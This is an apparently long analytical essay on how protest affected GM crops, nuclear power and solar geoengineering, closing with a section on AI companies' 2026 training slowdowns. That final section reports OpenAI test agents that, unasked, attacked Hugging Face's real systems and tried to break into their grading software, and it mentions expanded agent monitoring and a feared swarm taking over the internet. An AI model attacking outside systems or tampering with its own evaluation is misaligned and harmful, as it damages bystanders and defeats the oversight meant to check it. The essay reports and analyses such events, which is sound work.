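In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of saying that beef was safe. American GM soya reached European ports later that year, mixed with ordinary soya. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Press coverage of GM crops grew and became more hostile, although neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

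Governments began to act before most supermarkets did. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. The British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients from its own products in March 1998, while Friends of the Earth was leafleting shoppers. By the spring of 1999 most big supermarkets had done the same, along with food manufacturers such as Unilever's British branch and Nestlé. That June five governments said they would refuse to approve any new GM crop, which was enough to block approvals for the whole Union.

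The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and May 2004, by which time it had stricter rules in place on labelling and tracing them. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* describes the campaigners' success in delaying the European Commission's plans as a rare achievement in EU policymaking. Approvals remained contentious after 2004. Tiberghien and Papic describe an "implosion" of the committee system in which national officials vote on approvals.

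### Why supermarkets gave way before seed companies

Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, attributes the anti-GM movement's success to the economic, organisational and cultural features of the industry it targeted. Seed companies sold to farmers, who liked crops that made weeds and insects easier to control. A worried shopper could not boycott Monsanto, the American company that led the GM seed business, but could easily switch supermarkets.

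Supermarkets also sold much of their food under their own names, which Levidow and Bijman argue made them more vulnerable to consumers' concerns. They lost little by giving up GM ingredients, because these offered shoppers little beyond a slightly lower price and supermarkets could replace them without changing their business. A seed company that gave up GM crops would have lost the products it had spent years developing.

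Retailers had another reason to follow one another. According to Levidow and Bijman, they developed common standards for non-GM grain partly to avoid competing over whose food was purest. Shared standards also made supplies interchangeable and helped retailers build supply chains across Europe. A supermarket that kept GM ingredients in 1999 would have stood out and attracted bad publicity, unlike Target, which could profit from complaints about Walmart.

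It is less clear how many shoppers would have refused the food. Two British chains began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in February 1996, and it was popular at first. Retailers may have responded as much to the threat of protests outside their shops as to falling sales.

### Monsanto's promise on sterile seed

Monsanto made one famous concession. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company that Monsanto was trying to buy, patented a way to make plants produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a campaign group, named the method "Terminator" and demanded a worldwide ban, arguing that it threatened poor farmers who save seed from their harvest. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded crop research for poor countries,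 urged Monsanto's directors to disavow the method.

That October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, wrote to Conway promising not to commercialise sterile-seed technology. The promise did not cover methods that switch individual traits on and off without making the seed sterile. In the mid-2000s Monsanto narrowed its description of the commitment to food crops and said it would keep the technology under review. It bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, but neither Monsanto nor anyone else has sold sterile seed.

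Monsanto kept its promise, but public pressure on the company was only part of the reason. In 2000 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that governments not approve even field tests of the technology for the time being. Monsanto also gave up little, because the method was years from working in the field and the company already used patents and contracts to stop customers from saving seed. The promise covered only this unfinished product, so Monsanto kept selling its other GM seeds and did not have to slow the rest of its research.

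### The weaker American movement

Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital* compares the British and American campaigns against GM food in the late 1990s. The British campaign effectively closed the market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact. By 2009, GM varieties covered at least 80% of the land that American farmers planted with soybeans, maize and cotton, according to Choices (2010), a magazine on farm economics.

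Activists had more places to apply pressure in Europe than in the United States. They could win over one national government at a time, Green parties belonged to several of those governments, and a few countries could block a decision for all of them. Federal agencies made the main decisions in the United States. American farmers had also planted GM crops widely before the public argument began, and GM ingredients went into food without a label.

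American food companies could still end a product when their brands were at risk, without any new legislation. Biofortified's *Gorillas and the Future of Crop Biotechnology* (2013) reports that McDonald's effectively ended Monsanto's insect-resistant potato, which American regulators had approved, with three phone calls. It asked its main suppliers of frozen fries whether they could provide only non-GM potatoes. The snack maker Frito-Lay quietly dropped its own GM potato project. Biofortified is a pro-biotechnology blog, and a new insecticide was competing with Monsanto's potato at the time, so the phone calls may not have been the only cause. But few buyers matter as much to potato growers as McDonald's does.

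### What happened to research

Field trials are the simplest measure of how much research on GM crops was close to the market. The number in Europe fell from a peak of 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The US Department of Agriculture authorised 1,194 field releases in 2002 and about 800 a year afterwards. Europe and the United States count trials differently, so the trend in each is more informative than the ratio between their totals.

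Some of the decline in Europe's GM crop trials came from sabotage. Activists destroyed trial crops, often secretly and at night, to make experiments more expensive. Extra security for one later British trial of GM wheat cost £180,000. Because sabotage is different from reputational pressure, the fall in trials is a poor measure of what criticism alone achieved.

Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett studied company and university research on quality traits in a 2009 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, summarised in UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*. Quality traits are features that matter to food processors or consumers, such as nutritional content and slower ripening, as opposed to traits that help farmers control weeds and insects. The team traced the history of 558 quality-trait innovations and surveyed another 49 that developers expected to finish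 by 2015. Work on these traits had begun well in the 1980s and should have grown as products reached the market, but it levelled off around 1998 and then declined.

Zilberman said the drop seemed "most closely linked" to Europe's halt on approvals and its effect on regulators elsewhere. The timing fits this explanation, and a fixed approval cost would be especially burdensome for quality traits. A hypothetical $20 million approval cost would be a tenth of the earnings from a maize trait that earns $200 million, but more than the entire earnings from a tomato trait that earns $15 million.

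The study did not compare the decline with what would have happened without the halt. The authors expected growth, but some quality traits may have been harder to develop or less popular than their inventors hoped. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, funded part of the research. The loss may still be real, but any estimate of its size depends on how much growth one assumes would otherwise have occurred.

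### Consumer rejection and regulation

If companies gave up on GM crops because they feared that customers might reject their products, rather than because governments refused approval, critics might be able to slow other technologies without any help from the state. In Europe the two causes are nearly impossible to separate, because retailers withdrew GM food and governments stopped approving new crops within about a year of each other. Shoppers also took national bans as a sign that something might be wrong with the food, and politicians took the supermarkets' decisions as a sign that voters did not want it.

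American cases better separate the effect of public opinion from the effect of regulation. Regulators had already approved the GM potato when its buyers turned against it. Monsanto shelved its herbicide-resistant wheat in May 2004, while American regulators were still reviewing it, because many North American farmers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would stop buying their wheat. In both cases the fear of losing customers stopped a product without a legal ban. The wheat case also shows that European and Japanese opinion could affect development in North America, although it did so only for a crop that depended heavily on exports to those markets.

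These are individual products, so they cannot show how much of the wider decline in quality traits buyers caused. Graff and his colleagues attributed the decline mainly to regulation, but the supermarkets turned against GM food at about the same time, so the timing does not rule them out as a cause.

### Pressure inside German drug companies

An earlier campaign in Germany shows how protest can change what a company does even when its customers are content. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) used 18 interviews, 295 newspaper articles and company records to follow six drug companies through the 1980s. The six made up about 80% of the country's research-intensive drug industry, and all were considering genetic engineering, mainly to make medicines such as insulin. The study ends in 1990, just before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect, so the law cannot explain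 the results.

Activists compared genetic engineering to nuclear power and to Nazi eugenics. They failed to start a consumer boycott, shareholders rejected their resolutions, and patients went on using genetically engineered drugs from abroad. Company leaders thought their claims were wrong. But the campaign still affected investment in several ways:

- **It weakened the technology's supporters.** Executives who championed biotechnology risked looking embattled and distracted. A former head of research recalled that some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them.
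- **It helped their internal rivals.** Chemists and managers of other divisions, who were competing for the same money, could cite public hostility as a reason to spend it elsewhere.
- **It made returns less certain.** Boehringer Mannheim got approval to expand a plant in Bavaria within months, while Hoechst waited at least four years in Frankfurt. One executive's rule of thumb was that a year's delay cut a drug's total return by 30%, whereas going 50% over the development budget cut it by only 10%.

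The companies reacted differently, depending on where they were and what else they sold.

| Company | Local opposition | Main business around 1985 | Response | Launched new biotech drugs in the 1990s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Strong | Chemicals and drugs | Decided in 1988 to make future biotech investments abroad | Few |
| Bayer | Strong | Chemicals and drugs | Set up production in California in 1988 | Few |
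| BASF | Moderate | Chemicals and drugs | Put its main biotech research centre near Boston | Few |
| Schering | Strong | Drugs and some chemicals | Held back, then bought two American biotech companies in 1990 | Yes |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Weak | Drugs | Carried on in Germany | Yes |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Weak | Drugs | Carried on at its existing sites | Yes |

A company with a chemicals division could invest in chemicals and expect a return within two or three years. Leaders of a specialist drug company saw biotechnology as unavoidable, so they compared one risky biotech project with another. They were also easier to unite, because more of them had trained in medicine or pharmacology. Moving abroad also created problems for Bayer, whose American work was split among units that had little experience of working together, some of which lacked the skills to bring a drug to market.

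Schering is the most informative case. It was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and mostly avoided the technology until new managers took over in 1989 and began selling its chemical businesses. It then invested heavily despite continuing opposition. This suggests that both a company's structure and its exposure to protest mattered. Weber and colleagues could not measure the two effects separately, however, because they studied only six companies and the diversified ones also faced more opposition. They found that differences in patents and access to outside knowledge could not explain which companies succeeded.

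Some regulation still affected companies before 1990, when the study ends. In Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked Hoechst's permits until a new government restored them, and activists used planning objections and lawsuits to delay other plants. The case shows that protest can work without a new law, but part of its power came from existing laws.

The campaign also did not clearly slow medical biotechnology as a whole. The American company Eli Lilly had sold genetically engineered insulin since 1982, and other foreign companies were competing to make the same drugs as the German companies. Hoechst and Bayer fell behind, but patients could get the medicines from competitors.

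### Where the work went

Crop research moved abroad too. In 2012 BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops intended only for the European market. By 2018 European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The industry also concentrated on fewer crops. Resistance to weedkillers and resistance to insects, the two traits that became dominant in American soybean, maize and cotton fields, had reached the market before the European halt. Few other GM crops have been planted widely. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe how some of the largest companies cut their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s, narrowed it to a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. They credit the protesters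 with forcing the industry to change course.

Protest is a weaker explanation for the falling number of seed companies. Moss (2009), in *Transgenic Seed Platforms*, found that regional seed companies in the United States gradually disappeared through consolidation, and that Monsanto, with its strong hold on patented traits, was largely responsible. This consolidation happened in the country where the protest movement was weakest. Moss also asked whether Monsanto had used its market power to shut out rivals and slow innovation. If so, some of the decline that Graff and his colleagues blamed on regulation might have happened even with continued crop approvals in Europe.

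Europe's withdrawal affected where companies developed the crops that earned the most money more than whether they developed them. Progress probably suffered more in quality traits and minor crops, which had fewer developers and smaller markets to fund continued research.

### What Harrison took from the case

Harrison, who compared six protest movements, also studied GM crops in more depth. This study took 70–80 hours and included a survey of six expert historians, but Harrison spent only about ten more hours drawing lessons for AI.

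Harrison's most hopeful lesson was that opinion can turn quickly without a disaster caused by the technology itself. BSE and Dolly were trigger events, meaning shocking news that made an existing worry feel urgent. Small protests could then attract wide coverage. Harrison suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers or mass redundancies might be trigger events for AI.

Another lesson was to talk about injustice. Opponents of GM crops had a villain in Monsanto, which some of them called "Monsatan", while AI protesters often blamed competition in general. Harrison thought AI protesters would attract more people by accusing executives of endangering everyone without their consent. The hunger striker who asked Amodei in 2025 what right he had to risk other people's lives made this kind of argument.

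Harrison saw a lack of political allies as the main obstacle. Green parties in government had turned public hostility to GM crops into national bans, but in 2023 no governing party supported a pause in AI. Events since then fit this view fairly well. Even after Coxon's resignation, the Senate's talks on AI safety soon stalled.

GM crops and AI differ greatly. GM crops had little strategic importance, whereas governments see AI as part of their rivalry. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, while many people use AI every day and would miss it. Harrison replied that pausing the training of new models would leave existing ones available, but users might still object to losing later improvements. A European supermarket could remove an ingredient from its shelves, whereas companies build AI into so many products that a comparable boycott would be hard to organise. Some AI researchers sympathise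 with the protesters, so tactics that worked against Monsanto might alienate useful allies.

A reader of the study objected that Europe's restrictions were a mistake. Harrison agreed that the crops were over-regulated and that scientists consider them safe. The case is evidence that a movement can restrict a technology without being right about the danger.

### Gene-edited plants in 2026

The EU has begun to relax its rules for some plants made with newer genetic methods. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered plants made with new methods of altering DNA at a chosen place. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments adopted a regulation that treats many of these plants more leniently. The European Commission says that the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but that the old rules cover the plants until it starts to apply on 17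 July 2028.

The regulation concerns targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants it could breed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and are exempt from most GM rules. Plants that resist weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. All other plants covered by the regulation fall into Category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. National governments may ban farmers from growing Category 2 plants. Organic farmers may not use either category.

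The new rules favour the quality traits whose development shrank after 1998. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat as one example. The rules also weaken the pressure that worked on supermarkets in the 1990s. Bags of category 1 seed must be labelled, but food made from the plants need not be, so shoppers will find this food harder to avoid.

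According to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (23 September 2026), the Slovak government and a group led by the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat have filed separate court cases against the EU regulation.

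## Nuclear power and solar geoengineering

Opponents of nuclear power could not ask consumers to buy something else, as opponents of GM food could, because households cannot choose which power station supplies their electricity. They targeted construction sites, licences and funding instead. Reactor construction fell steeply in several countries during the years of protest, but in the United States, utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the largest protests began. Critics of solar geoengineering stopped two university experiments with much less effort, but private and public funding for similar work has grown since.

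### How opposition could slow a reactor

A reactor takes years to build, needs a licence and runs up debt before it earns anything. Local protests stopped some projects outright. In the early 1960s, protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco (Heninger, *Resisted Technological Temptation*, AI Impacts, 2023). At Seabrook, New Hampshire, about 2,000 people occupied the building site in 1977. The plant was eventually finished, but according to the Dakota Digital Academy, delays after protests and legal challenges helped drive up its cost. Its main owner went bankrupt in 1988.

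Lawsuits and safety rules could affect every plant at once. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the government had to review the environmental effects of each reactor. The ruling held up licensing nationwide for more than a year. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and demanded approved evacuation plans. Heninger thinks rules that changed during construction did the most damage. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

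Delay is expensive because of interest. If a utility borrowed $2 billion at 10% a year to build a plant, then waited two years for permission to run it, it would owe another $420 million in interest.

It is harder to say how much protesters were responsible for the rules. AI Impacts offers two explanations and does not choose between them. Activists may have pushed for strict rules to slow nuclear power, or regulators may have had no reason to care whether anyone could afford to build a plant.

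### Four countries, four outcomes

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the anti-nuclear movements of the United States, Sweden, West Germany and France. The movements had similar goals and faced similar alliances of industry and officials. Kitschelt attributed their different results to how easily critics could get a hearing in each political system and how well the state could carry out its policies.

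| Country | Access for critics | State's power to carry out policy | Main methods of opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | Hearings, lawsuits, lobbying | Delay and higher costs, but no national decision to stop |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Political parties, a referendum in 1980 | A limit of twelve reactors and a promise to phase them out |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Site occupations, lawsuits | Long delays and stalemate |
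| France | Closed | Strong | Mass demonstrations, some violent | The programme continued with little change |

The French government announced its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. In West Germany, protesters could not get the ministries to listen to them either, but power was divided between the federal government, the states and the courts. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the federal system to delay construction.

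Lawsuits alone were not enough to stop nuclear construction. In *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, Boyle (1998) found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France as well as in the United States and West Germany, yet France went on building reactors. Kitschelt also warned against overrating the courts. Lawsuits in the United States and West Germany delayed developers and sometimes produced new rules, but up to 1986 no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

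One rival explanation is that France protected nuclear power because it had no strong oil industry to rely on instead. Kitschelt replied that Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries, yet both retreated from their nuclear plans.

However, researchers have mostly studied these same four countries, and a comparison of four can support several explanations. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the comparison to 18 countries, covering the period up to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Political institutions still mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among politicians and what the movement was asking for. Denmark, Ireland and Norway had no nuclear power stations when their movements began, so protesters there only had to keep nuclear power from starting. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study, supports the point about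 politicians, concluding that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

Sweden also shows why a promise is a poor measure of a movement's success. Parliament intended to close the country's reactors by 2010, but nuclear power still supplied over 40% of its electricity in the 2010s.

### Orders cancelled before Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered 251 reactors up to 1982 and had cancelled 100 of them by the end of that year. The dates come from the US Energy Information Administration study *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

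| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1973 | 79 | 7 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

At least 52 of the 100 reactor cancellations therefore came before the Three Mile Island accident. They included two reactors each at Fulton in Pennsylvania, Somerset in New York and Douglas Point in Maryland, and four that a New Jersey utility had planned under the name Atlantic. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) puts the share at 40%, but it counts cancellations up to 2010, so its total is larger. Utilities were also postponing reactors, and had deferred 70 by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

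US orders for nuclear reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to four in 1975, two years before protesters occupied the Seabrook construction site. Mass protest came too late to have caused that fall, although earlier lawsuits and local campaigns may have contributed. The best explanation is the oil crisis, which raised electricity prices and slowed the economy. Utilities that had expected demand to grow by 7% or more a year then found that they had planned too many power stations.

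The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for each cancellation from the utilities and from regulators' decisions. Slower growth in demand was a factor for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38 and cheaper alternatives for 18. State authorities refused permission for six. Many cancellations had several causes, so these figures add up to more than 100 and do not show how much each cause mattered.

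Opponents played a direct part in some of the cancellations. Residents fought the Bell plant because they feared it would warm Cayuga Lake in New York, and environmentalists opposed using the Hudson River to cool two reactors at Verplanck. These were three of the seven reactors cancelled in 1972. A 1976 California law led to the cancellation of four more by blocking new plants until the government had settled what to do with nuclear waste.

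The reasons companies give for cancelling reactors are not always reliable, because a company has a motive to blame protesters for a project it can no longer afford. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* reports that Georgia Power blamed citizen opposition and new regulations when it gave up two reactors at Vogtle in 1974, while critics blamed its management. The government study lists weak demand and lack of finance as reasons for the cancellations.

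Still, weak demand cannot fully explain the cancellations, because it should have hurt coal plants too, yet utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units over the same period. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more, took longer to build and had less predictable costs. Lawsuits and new rules made all three problems worse. Opposition may therefore have influenced which plants utilities cancelled, even where weak demand was the reason they cancelled any. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, listed doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power as one of five causes, alongside demand, finance, regulation and construction problems.

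### Why reactors became expensive

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that reactors do not inevitably become more expensive to build. They collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found that the steep American rise was unusual. Costs rose more gently in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and owns the plants. If rising costs are not inherent to the technology, politics and regulation are more plausible causes of the increases, and protest may have made more difference to the fate of nuclear power.

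Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected that conclusion. South Korea was the only country with falling costs in the modern period, and its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They also objected to including small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and 1960s, which make the early trend look better. They calculated that the study's €73 billion total for France should have been €106 billion with interest and some omitted engineering and start-up costs.

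Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if a plant were built in one night. A lawsuit that delays the opening of a finished plant adds a lot of interest but almost nothing to the overnight cost. Their figures therefore understate how much opponents could add to a project's cost by delaying it.

Both sides agree that Three Mile Island raised American costs. Their data also suggest that protest doesn't fully explain rising costs, since costs rose in France too, where protesters had little influence. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, reports that costs went from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, so in some countries the rise began before the big demonstrations.

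*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard American reactor between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Only some of this was due to safety rules. According to a 1988 government cost database, the causes were the spread of regulations, but also builders' reactions to them, rework and low morale. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

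The researchers could separate the effect of safety rules only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Interference from safety inspections and checks accounted for about 30% of the increase, design changes for another 30%, and other productivity losses on site for most of the rest. Safety often influenced the design changes too, so its total share was probably more than 30%. But the building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and most of the increase came after 1987, by which time utilities had long since stopped ordering reactors.

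None of these studies estimates how much of the slowdown protest caused. Slower growth in electricity demand best explains the collapse of orders in 1974 and 1975. Regulation contributed to over a third of the cancellations up to 1982 and to an unknown but substantial part of the later rise in costs. Protest was one of several reasons for the regulation.

### Phase-outs and the revival of demand

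Cost is a much weaker explanation for why some countries closed working reactors. A finished plant is cheap to run, so closing it early usually loses money. Italy nevertheless shut all four of its plants by 1990, after anti-nuclear positions won 70–80% of the vote in a post-Chernobyl referendum. A later government tried to restart the programme, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after Fukushima.

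Germany has not started building a reactor since 1982, and it closed its last ones in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the German reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents saved about $0.2 billion a year. Protest had helped make the phase-out possible, but governments ordered it, and the final decision came after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

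By 2026 much of the hostility in the United States had faded. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* (2026) reported that liberal Democrats and environmentalists, the groups that had led the protests fifty years earlier, were now promoting nuclear power. Technology companies wanted it for their data centres. A briefing by the Carnegie Endowment found that American support for nuclear power had been rising for a decade and that more than half the public favoured expanding it.

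Support was therefore growing well before the rush to power AI, though new demand made it more urgent. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* argues, however, that most environmental groups remain doubtful or opposed but have lost influence. The institute favours nuclear power, so it has reason to welcome that conclusion. Opposition could return. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will resist new plants if they carry the risks and get few of the benefits.

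The stigma around nuclear power seems to have lasted roughly two generations, but it may have held back construction for only part of that time. For much of the period, American utilities had little need for large new power stations, so they might have built few reactors even if the public had liked them. The effects of protest can also outlast the stigma. Germans may come to regret their nuclear phase-out, but they could not restart reactors that have already been dismantled.

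### Harvard's balloon experiment

Solar geoengineering was at a much earlier stage when its critics organised. Researchers had studied it mostly with computer models, and a Harvard team planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to check those models against measurements. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust, far too little to affect the climate, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and scattered sunlight.

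The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing anything. In February the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to demand its cancellation. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami, and argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop and would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

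At the end of March 2021, an independent advisory committee recommended that Harvard's team postpone the balloon flight until it had consulted people in Sweden. No law required Harvard to follow this advice, but the university had set up the committee in 2019 to make the research more legitimate, and the team would have lost that legitimacy by ignoring it. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, had also withdrawn.

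In March 2024 Harvard announced that Frank Keutsch, the lead scientist of SCoPEx, was no longer pursuing the experiment, which had never flown. Keutsch said he wanted to concentrate on other research into solar geoengineering, and the university planned to use the equipment for other atmospheric science. David Keith, another leading member of the team, had moved to the University of Chicago the year before. Criticism clearly caused the suspension in 2021. Whether it also caused the cancellation three years later is less certain, because Keith had left and Keutsch gave scientific reasons. But if SCoPEx had been allowed to fly in 2021, it would probably have produced results by 2024.

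### Alameda and the non-use agreement

Two weeks after Harvard's announcement, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were testing a machine for marine cloud brightening, a form of solar geoengineering that would make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. The researchers had given the public little warning, and city officials said they had not known about the tests.

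In May 2024 the city ordered the researchers to stop, saying the work violated the museum's lease. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable risk to health, but the council voted unanimously in June not to let the tests resume. Secrecy probably hurt the project more than concerns about the salt did. Unlike Harvard's committee, the council had legal power over the site, so this was not a case of reputational pressure alone.

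Other critics, including Frank Biermann of Utrecht University, proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in January 2022. Governments that joined would ban outdoor experiments, refuse to fund the technology's development or grant patents for it, never deploy it, and oppose its promotion in international bodies. More than 500 academics have supported the proposal. They argue that no fair system could govern the world's temperature, and that research makes eventual use more likely. Over 100 scientists replied in a 2023 letter that governments would need research to decide whether to use the technology.

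African environment ministers backed the non-use of solar geoengineering in 2023. But at the UN Environment Assembly the following year, governments could not agree even to set up a group of experts on the subject.

### Stardust and the British programme

Private work on solar geoengineering grew during the same years. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up founded in 2023, is developing its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it from aircraft. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised another $60 million, bringing its total to $75 million. It planned to begin high-altitude tests in April 2026, with the particles kept inside a modified aircraft. The company says it would deploy the technology only at the request of governments.

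Stardust is less exposed to reputational pressure than Harvard was. It does not answer to a university committee, and its scientists do not depend on academic colleagues for their jobs. Critics have attacked it for secrecy and for seeking to profit from control of the climate, but its investors knew about such objections when they invested. However, governments are its only likely customers, so it will have no one to sell to if they come to see the technology as shameful.

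In May 2025 Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency also announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including five projects with small outdoor experiments. At the start of 2026 the programme was committed to testing ways to thicken Arctic sea ice and brighten clouds, among other things. One project would send tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back without releasing any. The agency required researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before each outdoor test, the step that Harvard had left until too late. The British government said it did not support deploying the technology.

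### Law, cost and exposure

Where protest against nuclear power had a clear effect, it worked largely through law. American opponents used hearings and lawsuits, Californians secured a statute, and Italian voters and German governments closed the reactors. Cost was the main channel only in places such as the United States, where delay and new rules made unfinished plants harder to pay for. It cannot explain the closures in Italy and Germany, where the plants already worked. Bodega Bay is an exception to both patterns, since a local campaign stopped that plant when there were few national rules.

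Criticism stopped Harvard's SCoPEx balloon experiment more directly than it stopped reactors. The experiment was small, it earned no money, and the people running it cared what outsiders thought. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on reactors by the time they cancelled the hundredth, while Harvard could give up a balloon flight at little expense. Not all public research is this vulnerable. The British programme shows that a funder that expects criticism and consults people first can plan outdoor work that a lone university team could not carry through.

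The claim that criticism left room for private developers is only partly right. Stardust appeared after SCoPEx had stalled, but there is no evidence that it would have stayed away if Harvard's balloon had flown. Better measurements might even have made the field more attractive to investors. Private developers that can ignore criticism still need somewhere they can legally operate. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on solar geoengineering. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025, in part because of a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

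## The slowdown pledges of AI companies in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training on their most advanced models. This went further than the product delays and contract changes that critics of AI companies had won before. But the delays lasted only weeks, and it is too early to tell whether they slowed AI development at the frontier. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents involving its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic said no accident prompted its delay, so criticism may have played a larger part in its decision.

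### An accident in July and a pause in August

In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, many of the agents attacked the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

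The attack did little damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also saw the attack as more than one company's failure, because similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

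On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

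According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Some of the work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents during training, which uses an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used by the work it monitors and so slows research by a small but lasting amount.

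Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. A model that is nearly ready to launch has already finished most of its training, so the pause probably did not cause the lull in frontier releases that August. GPT-6 Astra was out by early September. OpenAI began a new training run on 28 August, only ten days after it announced the pause.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls.

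### The September endorsements

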